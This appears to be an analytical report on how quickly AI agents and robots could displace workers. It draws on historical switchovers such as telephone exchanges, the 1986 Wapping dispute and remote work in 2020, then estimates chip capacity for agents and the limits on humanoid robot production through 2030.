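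Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might not automate even one well-understood task. In the model, several activities rely on one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating the shared task saves α/2 on each activity, but the firm loses a benefit β if the activity is still manual, because the two no longer fit together. If α/2 is 10 cents and β is 15 cents, each unit costs 5 cents more. Automating the shared task alone loses money whenever β is greater than α/2, even if the machine is free, so the firm has to change the surrounding activities too or wait.

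### Wapping, January 1986

On Friday, January 24, 1986, the print unions at News International, Rupert Murdoch's British newspaper company, went on strike. The company dismissed all 5,500 strikers the next day, according to Blissett's *Fatally Divided?*, a study based on interviews with union officers. *The Times* missed its Saturday issue, but on Monday the company printed it at a new plant in Wapping, east London, without its old printers.

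The company had been preparing for months. By June 1985 maintenance workers were warning the other unions that it was recruiting a second workforce and that contractors were equipping Wapping to print all of its titles. Managers replied that the plant was for a new paper, the *London Post*. In early September someone smuggled out a dummy copy of *The Sun* printed there. Brenda Dean, who led one of the print unions, recalls in History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011) that Murdoch had also signed a contract with a lorry company so that the rail unions could not stop the papers. In December the company's solicitors advised that dismissing the workforce would be cheapest during a strike.

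Union officers told Blissett that a strike in September would have won, because Murdoch could not yet produce the papers without their members. Having lost, the officers had a motive to believe this, but Andrew Neil, who edited *The Sunday Times* at the time, agreed that the company could not have survived more than a few days of lost sales. If they are right, Murdoch succeeded in replacing the workers only because he had four more months to prepare.

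The switch also needed the journalists, who were not being replaced. At Wapping, they would type their articles straight into the production system, so compositors would no longer be needed to set them. The company offered each journalist £2,000 to move and threatened to dismiss those who refused. Macintyre reports that on the Sunday night, the journalists at *The Times* voted three to one to go.

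It is hard to say how many of the jobs went to machines. According to *The Wapping Dispute*, a page by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, 670 new printers did the work of 6,800 people in Fleet Street, the papers' old home. That is a 90 percent cut, but the unions had previously decided how many people worked each shift, so some of the lost jobs may have been unnecessary even with the old equipment. New staff also took over some jobs that machines had not eliminated.

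The technology already existed in 1978, when the previous owner of *The Times* tried to let journalists enter their own text and gave way after a year-long dispute. Measured from that attempt, the lag before the workers were replaced was more than seven years. Installing the equipment in secret also had a precedent. Winsbury (1986) recalled in *Why Wapping?* that in 1814 an earlier proprietor of *The Times* secretly installed a steam press in a separate building and told the printers only when it was already printing the paper.

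### The move home in spring 2020

The fastest change on a national scale came with Covid-19, and it did not involve replacing workers with machines. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020. Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Remote Work*, surveyed Americans in the first week of April and again in early May. Of those who had been employed before the pandemic, about half were now working from home, and 35 percent had switched to it from commuting. Employers had laid off or furloughed another 10 percent because of the pandemic.

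The half of workers who worked from home exceeded the 37 percent of jobs that Dingel and Neiman thought could be done entirely at home. Presumably many people did whatever part of their work they could at home and left the rest undone. Employers and customers accepted this because it was an emergency.

Employers could move to remote work this fast because workers already had laptops, broadband, video calls and shared files. Firms had bought these over many years for other purposes, such as travel and evening work, so the equipment was in place although hardly anyone had planned for a pandemic. The same people also stayed in their jobs, and when a form was missing or a procedure didn't work from home, someone who knew the business found a way round it. An employer who replaces its staff with AI agents loses those people just when such problems appear. The episode shows how quickly firms can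 reorganise screen work, but is much weaker evidence of how quickly they can do without the workers.

### Preparation and switch

Preparation here means everything that must be ready before machines can take over the work, including equipment, tests, contracts and staff for the tasks the machines cannot do. The switch is the transfer of work from people to machines.

| Case | Preparation | Switch | What set the date |
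|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone exchange in one US city | 2–3 years, after decades of development | Minutes | One telephone company |
| News International | At least 7 months, more than 7 years after the first attempt | One weekend | One owner, once the unions struck |
| Office work moving home | Years, for other purposes | About 3 weeks | A pandemic |

A switch can be very quick, but its speed is weak evidence of how long the lead-up took. These cases were also chosen because they were fast, so we cannot infer from them how common such changes are.

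What made workers lose their jobs at the same time, shown in the last column, matters as much as the preparation. The operators in a city lost their work together because one company ran the exchange, and the printers did because one man owned the papers. The 2020 case is the only one in which thousands of separate employers acted at once, and a deadly virus and government orders forced them to. When an occupation is spread across thousands of employers, they normally switch at different times, even if each could do it over a weekend, as News International did.

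The best counterexample to the pattern of long preparation comes from Feigenbaum and Gross themselves, who point out that some automation replaces people in tasks that have little connection to others. Washing machines took over laundering this way, and robots that check supermarket shelves for missing goods need few other changes. Some screen work looks similar. A publisher who sends texts to a freelance translator can send the next one to an AI system without reorganising anything, and the translator loses paid hours without being dismissed. None of these examples includes evidence that an occupation lost half its hours within weeks, but they show that automation does not always need years of preparation.

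### How much preparation AI still needs

For screen work, firms already have the computers and can open an account with an AI provider in minutes. But an account is not enough to replace workers, just as a dial telephone could not replace operators without an automatic exchange. An agent that takes over a claims handler's job needs access to the insurer's records and payment system, instructions for the unusual cases that staff now settle from memory, and someone to take the cases it cannot finish. The firm would also want a trial like the dummy *Sun*, such as a month in which agents handle a department's full workload while the staff still do it too. Most firms are not close to this, since fewer than one in five in the United States used AI in any business function around the start of 2026. AEI's *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* also concludes from the switchboards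 that adoption depends on how a technology fits into the rest of the firm.

This preparation could go much faster than AT&T's in two ways. A company that sells payroll or customer-service software can build an agent into its product once and offer it to thousands of customers, whereas AT&T had to rewire every exchange. Firms can also prepare with weaker AI. If an agent already drafts replies to customers and an employee approves each one, the provider can switch to a better model overnight through the same connection, and the firm only has to stop checking most of the replies. Preparation would then be finished before the capability arrived, as it was in 2020 but not for the operators or the printers.

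This possibility also weakens a reassurance from Feigenbaum and Gross. They note that telephone companies had to plan conversions in advance, which gave young women time to choose other careers, and they think it unlikely that automation today would remove as large a share of local jobs with less warning. Their reasoning holds as long as the preparation is visible and serves no other purpose. A firm that installs agents to help its staff may be preparing to replace them without having decided to, and no one would get much notice.

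An individual employer could plausibly replace workers within weeks if its AI agents already do most of the job under supervision. For this to happen across a whole occupation, most employers would also need a reason to stop supervising the agents at about the same time. A new model released to everyone on the same day could prompt this, though firms would still differ in how much they trusted it.

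Physical work has almost none of this head start. Even the American factories that converted to war production in 1942 already had buildings, tools and trained workers, whereas few workplaces today have robots that need only better software. The automatic exchange is a closer comparison, because it required manufacturing equipment and installing it site by site.

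## How many digital workers the world's chips and power can run

If most employers in an occupation stopped supervising their agents in the same month, all those agents would need computing power at once. A short formula shows how much work they could do:

human hours replaced = chips × agents per chip × hours each agent runs × human hours replaced per agent-hour

The first three terms give capacity in agent-hours. Chips are the easiest to count, while the number of agents per chip and the value of an agent-hour can each vary more than tenfold.

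### From memory shipments to agents

The most useful recent estimate comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, by Li and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI. They started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because a shortage of it limits how many chips manufacturers can finish. They calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the shipments from 2025 through 2027 could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once, counting one continuously running session of a model as one agent.

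According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable ones. An agent running all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, who work about 40 hours each. The agents would match the working hours of 140 to 720 million full-time employees (the unrounded agent counts must be about 33 and 171 million). Li and Bye compare this with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

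Most of these chips do not exist yet. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If memory shipments grow at the same rate, only a little over a third of the three-year total will have shipped by the end of 2026, enough for roughly 12 to 60 million frontier agents.

### Why a chip may run one agent or dozens

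The gap between 30 million and 1.9 billion comes entirely from the choice of model. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a machine can serve at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the older H200 ran 1.4. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, their 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million chips. Each of those chips would run only about one to five agents on frontier models.

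The number of digital workers a chip can run depends as much on the length of their work as on the size of the model. To write each new token (a word or part of one), the chip must read the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and a cache, which stores the model's earlier calculations on the session's text. Many sessions can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own cache, which grows as the session gets longer.

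Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory moves 576 terabytes a second, so one reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose the rack serves B sessions together, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. In milliseconds, the whole batch then takes about

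- 869 + 0.5B for moving data, and
- 1.5B for calculation.

The two can overlap, so the slower one determines the speed. They take equal time at about 870 sessions. Adding sessions up to that number raises the rack's total output, because the sessions share each read of the weights, but adding more only slows every session down. With 25,000 tokens to read, that number falls to about 130.

Real machines fall short of this ideal, so Epoch AI adjusted the model to match 111 test runs. It then estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million when it contained 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per session, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept, those totals would support about 570 million and 14 million sessions respectively. An agent that answers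 short customer questions is close to the first case, and one that works through a large body of code or a long legal file is close to the second.

### Why estimates of digital workers differ so much

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covered only tasks that AI could already do. It started from a figure of about 19 trillion tokens a day, based partly on OpenAI's chips and partly on ChatGPT's traffic, and the result depended on how many tokens were treated as equivalent to a day of human work.

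| What counts as a day's work | Calculation | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thought at 380 words a minute | 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Eight times the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people one hour | 19 trillion ÷ 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| The computing power of a human brain running all day | 10²⁵ ÷ about 10²⁰ operations | about 100,000 |

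For the same company and chips, the highest result is 800 times the lowest. The first method assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, which overvalues the model's tokens when it writes pages of reasoning to fix a small bug and undervalues them when it translates a text with almost no deliberation. The brain method depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a brain does, and assumes that AI needs the same amount to do the same work. The middle method is the most useful for estimating displacement because it starts from finished tasks, but these were all software tasks, so the result could be far off for other work, such as an insurance clerk's.

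The 2026 estimate is larger mainly because it covers three years of worldwide chip shipments, while the 2025 estimate covered only OpenAI's chips for running models, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip). The 2026 estimate also counts sessions running day and night, whatever they achieve, while the 2025 estimate was meant to count days of human work.

The number of digital workers also depends on how speed is counted. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that one leading company would run about a million copies of its best model at 50 times human speed. Measured by human thinking time, those million copies would count as 50 million workers. A count of digital workers therefore means little without the model, session length and speed.

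### What an agent-hour is worth

The conversion to full-time employees assumes that an agent does as much in an hour as a person. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates that agents write code and documents 10 to 100 times faster than people, because they work directly on the files and split the work between many sessions. When agents have to use office software through its screens and menus, the post estimates that they are no faster than people. In tests they took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and later steps could take three times as long as earlier ones. An accountant's work includes both kinds of task, so software that agents can use directly would raise capacity without more chips.

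Agents often produce work that a client would reject, which lowers the value of an agent-hour. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index was launched.

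Epoch AI also tested models on its own work. An October 2026 report, listed under its *AI adoption and use*, concluded that frontier models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at more open-ended ones. In November, according to its *Our latest work*, none of six models met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability.

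The amount of human labour replaced depends partly on how long people spend checking and fixing the work, so it would be wrong to multiply 140 million workers by 15.8 percent. Work that falls slightly short may need only a few corrections, or someone may have to start again. Suppose a firm gives an agent tasks that would each take a person one hour, the agent succeeds on a share s of them, and staff redo the rest. If checking each result takes c hours, the firm saves s − c hours per task on average. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, it saves nothing once checking takes more than nine and a half minutes. At 90 percent with six minutes of checking, it saves 48 minutes. Small improvements in quality can therefore raise the human hours replaced much faster than they raise a test score.

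This discount is right for today's agents but too large for the test for displacement within weeks, which requires that AI already succeed at most of the work when the three months begin. The number of copies a chip can run then depends on how much computing the first good enough model needs. That model may be large and think for a long time about each step, so a chip could run fewer copies of it than of Fable 5.

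### How fast the total can grow

Capacity is growing quickly by the standards of most industries. Over three months, however, even these rates add only a quarter to a half.

| Measure | Growth in a year | Growth in three months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.3× |
| Capacity to run agents, over the latest year | 4.6× | 1.5× |

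The second row comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the third from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and newer machines have improved more in these than in calculation. Even the *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027* assumed that total computing power would grow only 2.25-fold a year.

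Chip manufacturers could not fill a sudden rush of orders within the three months. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor part of an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and join it to its memory about 8 weeks before, in a step called advanced packaging. An order placed the day AI mastered an occupation would therefore produce no finished chips for almost four months, unless the manufacturer had parts in stock. Only AI running on chips already installed or on their way could displace workers within weeks.

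Over a longer period, the supply of memory and packaging limits how fast AI chip production can grow. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both for their AI chips in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor production. If memory and packaging became plentiful, chip factories could in principle switch from making phone and laptop chips to making AI chips. Packaging has already expanded fast, from 13,000–16,000 wafers (the discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Using figures from the memory maker Micron, Epoch AI values the market for high-bandwidth memory at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Individual suppliers can grow faster, as Broadcom did when it doubled the computing power of its shipments of Google's AI chips between the second and third quarters of 2026.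 But Epoch AI points out that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster increase across the whole industry would require dramatic economic changes.

### Power and buildings

Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips they count temporarily unused.

Wccftech reports that in the agent test, a GB300 system running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 61,400 agents per megawatt. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need roughly 31 gigawatts, about 6 percent of average US electricity generation. This is probably too low, since it implies slightly less than one kilowatt per chip. If cooling, networks and other equipment brought the total to two kilowatts per chip, the same chips would need 66 gigawatts. Running frontier models on them would take about as much power but support far fewer agents.

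A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and its developer needs land, permits and a grid connection, any of which local residents may oppose. These delays can slow the growth of capacity for years, especially where the grid is already full, but they do not affect chips already running.

Operators short of power can add agents on their existing grid connections by replacing old chips. An H200 system supports 2,600 agents per megawatt on the same model, and NVIDIA says the GB300 can support up to 20 times as many for a particular set of speed requirements. Power is therefore less of a limit than the number of gigawatts alone would suggest, though the replacement chips would need memory from the same limited supply.

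### Whether scarce computing would protect jobs

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, has argued that scarce computing would make AI labour more expensive than human labour. If employers all tried to automate at once, they would bid up the price of computing until it was cheaper to keep people. The firm has a stake in the debate because it trades in markets that move with expectations about AI, but the mechanism it describes is economically sound.

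There is evidence that computing could become scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while use was growing roughly tenfold. It also looked at the most intensive users, including Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple, which reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day on tokens. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as intensively, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the newest chips of late 2025 could supply for very long sessions. Epoch AI expected the price of tokens from large models to rise, and noted that Anthropic had already reduced usage limits at peak hours.

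But the price of a token from the largest model differs from the cost of doing a particular job. Stewart describes research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. By their measure, AI was getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing had. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the cost fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI has also argued that a difficult new task may be expensive to run at first, but that the cost of the same capability then drops quickly. Smaller models catch up, so employers whose work does not get harder can use them instead of the largest ones.

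Both effects can operate at once. Suppose the first model able to do an occupation's work costs ten times as much as the workers. If prices fell at the measured rate, it would still cost more than five times as much after three months, and would match their wages after about eleven. Citadel Securities' limit could therefore prevent displacement within weeks but would be much weaker against displacement within two years. A sudden rush of demand could slow the fall in price, since Roodman and Emberson measured it during years when no whole occupation was switching to AI. The price of doing a job may also fall more slowly than they measured because a small model can match a benchmark more easily than it can do a job.

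Computing prices are already close enough to wages to affect which jobs AI replaces first. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing revenue by the number of agents gives about $45 per agent-hour with the lower estimates of both, and about $18 with the higher ones. If an agent writes code ten times faster than a person, the work a person does in an hour would cost $1.80 to $4.50. In office software, where the agent is no faster, an hour's work would cost $18 to $45, which is more than many clerks earn. Scarce computing would therefore protect form-filling jobs longer than programming jobs, unless software makers let agents bypass the menus.

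The same revenue figures suggest a possible glut of chips. AI companies' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year, well below what the new chips could earn at today's prices. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will catch up. If it does not, providers will have to cut prices or leave chips idle, and Citadel Securities' argument will be much weaker.

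### Enough for an occupation, a country or the world

Companies can't use all of this computing to replace workers, because they also train models on it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its computing power to run models. Li and Bye more cautiously assumed that a fifth would go to paying customers. Some jobs also can't be done around the clock. Agents can process a backlog of invoices overnight, but most customers call during the day, and an agent that works only during office hours replaces one full-time worker rather than 4.2.

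The table below shows how many agents it would take to replace half the hours of three groups of workers, if one agent-hour replaced one human hour. The low figure in each range is for agents that work day and night, and the high figure is for agents that work only office hours. The US row applies Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent to about 160 million jobs. The world row is based on the assumption that a fifth of 3.5 billion workers do screen work.

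| Work to replace | Agents needed | Frontier agents available, end of 2026 | Frontier agents available, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the hours of a US occupation with 3 million workers | 0.4–1.5 million | 2.4–12 million | 7–34 million |
| Half of US screen work | 7–30 million | 2.4–12 million | 7–34 million |
| Half of the world's screen work | 80–350 million | 2.4–12 million | 7–34 million |

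The chips already installed could do the work of a single screen occupation, even a large one, if employers outbid the current users, so capacity alone does not rule out displacement within weeks. For all US screen work, there would probably be too little computing power at the end of 2026 and perhaps just enough a year later. On either date, there is too little to run frontier models for half of the world's screen work. By the end of 2027, a fifth of the chips could run about 380 million agents on a model as cheap to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would be enough for that half if such a model could do the jobs. Most of the chips are in the United States, where 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so employers elsewhere would often depend on agents running abroad.

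These results could shift tenfold in either direction. If each agent did ten hours of human work in an hour, a fifth of the chips could cover half of US screen work even at the end of 2026. If the first model good enough for an occupation needed ten times as much computing as today's frontier models, the low estimate for 2026 would fall to 240,000 agents, too few to cover even the occupation of 3 million workers. Agents could not fully cover that occupation until more chips arrived or the model needed less computing, which at recent rates would take months rather than decades.

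## How many robots can be built, and how soon

The sum for physical work has robots where the earlier one had chips:

human hours replaced = robots × hours each robot works × human hours replaced per robot-hour

A chip may run dozens of agents, but a robot has only one body and can do only one job at a time.

### What factories make now

For Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots of five types factories made in 2025, and how quickly output had been doubling:

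| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are household vacuum cleaners. Humanoids are the smallest group, but they matter most for replacing workers quickly, because a human-shaped robot could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

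Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. Among market research firms, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (GDN Online, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures for Chinese makers alone. One count is above 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) and another is above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The counts probably differ over what qualifies as a humanoid, and over whether robots that makers keep for themselves are shipments.

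Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 over the first nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 2025 figure in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and implies a doubling time of just under seven months. Using the highest count for 2026 instead of the lowest would roughly double the starting point and, at this pace, bring any later milestone forward by about seven months.

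Few of these robots do a worker's job. Counterpoint Research estimates that in the first half of 2026 more than 60 percent went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and about 19 percent served or guided visitors. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) instead puts more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial applications". The two figures are compatible only if "commercial" includes uses such as dancing at events or greeting shoppers, which it probably does. Shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the growth in the third quarter, and industrial use still consisted mainly of trials.

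An earlier forecast from Counterpoint Research put logistics, manufacturing and car making at 72 percent of installations in 2027, which would require their share to rise about fourfold in a year. Robot dogs are further along in industrial use, which accounted for about 40 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026).

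### Planned factories and delivered robots

Tesla plans to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year at Fremont, California, in the space where it used to build two car models. It stopped making the cars in early May 2026 and took out the old lines in 46 days, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026). By October it had installed most of the new line. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", according to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

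Actual output was far lower. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the spring and several hundred a week in August. At 500 a week, Tesla would make 26,000 a year, less than 3 percent of the plan. Tesla used most of the robots for its own testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas, and the version Tesla intends to sell still had to pass stricter durability tests.

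At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December, Musk said production of Optimus robots at scale would begin around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla has started on a second, larger factory in Texas, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. But Musk did not say how many robots "at scale" means, and Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Tesla's quarterly report shows a dash instead of a figure for the Optimus line's capacity.

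Other American companies also make far fewer robots than they plan to. Agility's target for its RoboFab factory is 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500. Binder notes that Figure and 1X have opened factories that could each make about 10,000 a year, and that Tesla has not yet delivered the 10,000 robots it promised for 2025. In 2025, Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, while the Chinese firms AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026).

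Manufacturers may be able to build robots much faster than current deliveries suggest, because a company has little reason to make 10,000 machines that cannot yet do useful work. An estimate of how fast production could rise therefore has to assume that the robots are good enough and that the orders arrive.

### How fast output could grow

Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual tasks, so buyers would take every robot that factories could make and money would not limit production. They estimate output in two ways, from past growth and from the factories and parts needed to make robots.

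If the trends of 2022 to 2025 continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in that figure. Output doubles easily when it starts at a few hundred, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so their purchases are weak evidence of demand from employers. They consider the slower trend for robot dogs more reliable, because customers already use the dogs for inspection and security.

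The evidence on how a sudden rush of orders affects output comes from wars. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock, so 1.25 means growth of 25 percent a year. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
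| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière base their speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 on the cases they find most comparable. They exclude synthetic rubber, an industry that started from almost nothing and needed four years even with wartime funding. They also exclude drones, but that case is useful because producers went from small workshops to more than two million drones a year without first building large factories.

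They then consider a scenario in which the rush begins at the end of 2027. They assume that factories are by then making 200,000 humanoids a year and that output is doubling every nine months, which multiplies it by about 2.5 each year. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 raises that annual multiple to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, production reaches roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, in line with the 10 to 30 million that Denain and Rivière report for the end of 2030.

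Robot production could grow faster than wartime tank production did, because demand for a machine that replaces manual workers could be much larger, which would draw in more money and effort. It could also grow more slowly, because wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, while no one can currently order them to build robots.

### Factories and workers

The first delay is building factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if funding is unlimited. Construction there usually takes 10 to 12 months, and in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Western firms can save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

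The number of factories needed depends on how many robots each one can make. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet, and if it reached 60 percent of its target, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. That rate is a reasonable assumption because car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, though RoboFab's present output is at least twelve times lower. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

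Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build those factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The second figure may be too low. RoboFab is planned to have 500 staff, and at its ratio of staff to robots the 20 factories would need nearly 800,000 people, although large plants should need fewer per robot. The world's manufacturers could find and train even 800,000 people while the factories were being built, so labour is unlikely to be the binding limit.

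### Why gears limit humanoids

In the last step, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number needed for one humanoid robot. This gives an upper limit on how many robots could be built each year. No one would reach it in practice, because it assumes that robot makers get the entire supply.

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes enough cameras (7 billion a year), batteries, bearings and wiring for far more robots than anyone plans to build. Reducers would run out first. Torque sensors, which measure the turning force in a joint, would run out at 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors at about 4.5 million.

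A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. A small electric motor spins fast but with little force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 makes the joint turn a hundred times more slowly than the motor and, apart from friction, with a hundred times the force, so a motor that fits inside a thigh can lift the leg. The gears must also fit together with almost no play, or the hand at the end of the arm would wobble. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types:

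| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The ceiling of 500,000 was about 30 times the number of humanoids produced in 2025, but only about nine times the likely number for 2026. If production kept doubling at its recent rate, it would reach the ceiling in less than two years.

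But the supply of reducers can grow. They are made to tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, so their factories do not need clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a rush of orders, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a rush could increase output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

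### The estimate for 2030

Putting factories and parts together, Denain and Rivière arrive at these yearly rates of production for the end of 2030:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

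For humanoids, this is somewhat below the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison. Much of 2028 would go into building factories and expanding the supply of reducers, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

The figures assume that the rush starts at the end of 2027, which requires robots that can do most manual tasks by then. They also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, without help from superhuman AI or from robots that build robots. Such help could speed up the expansion, mainly after the first few waves of production.

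Market forecasts, which do not assume a sudden leap in ability, are much lower. IDC (2026) expects shipments of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 a year by then for China alone, excluding robots that makers use themselves. Such forecasts have recently been too cautious. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 figure for China from 28,000 to 50,000 in a single revision. Even so, a rush of orders would have to raise output to 10 to 20 times what the market researchers expect to reach 5 to 10 million.

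### A billion robots from car factories

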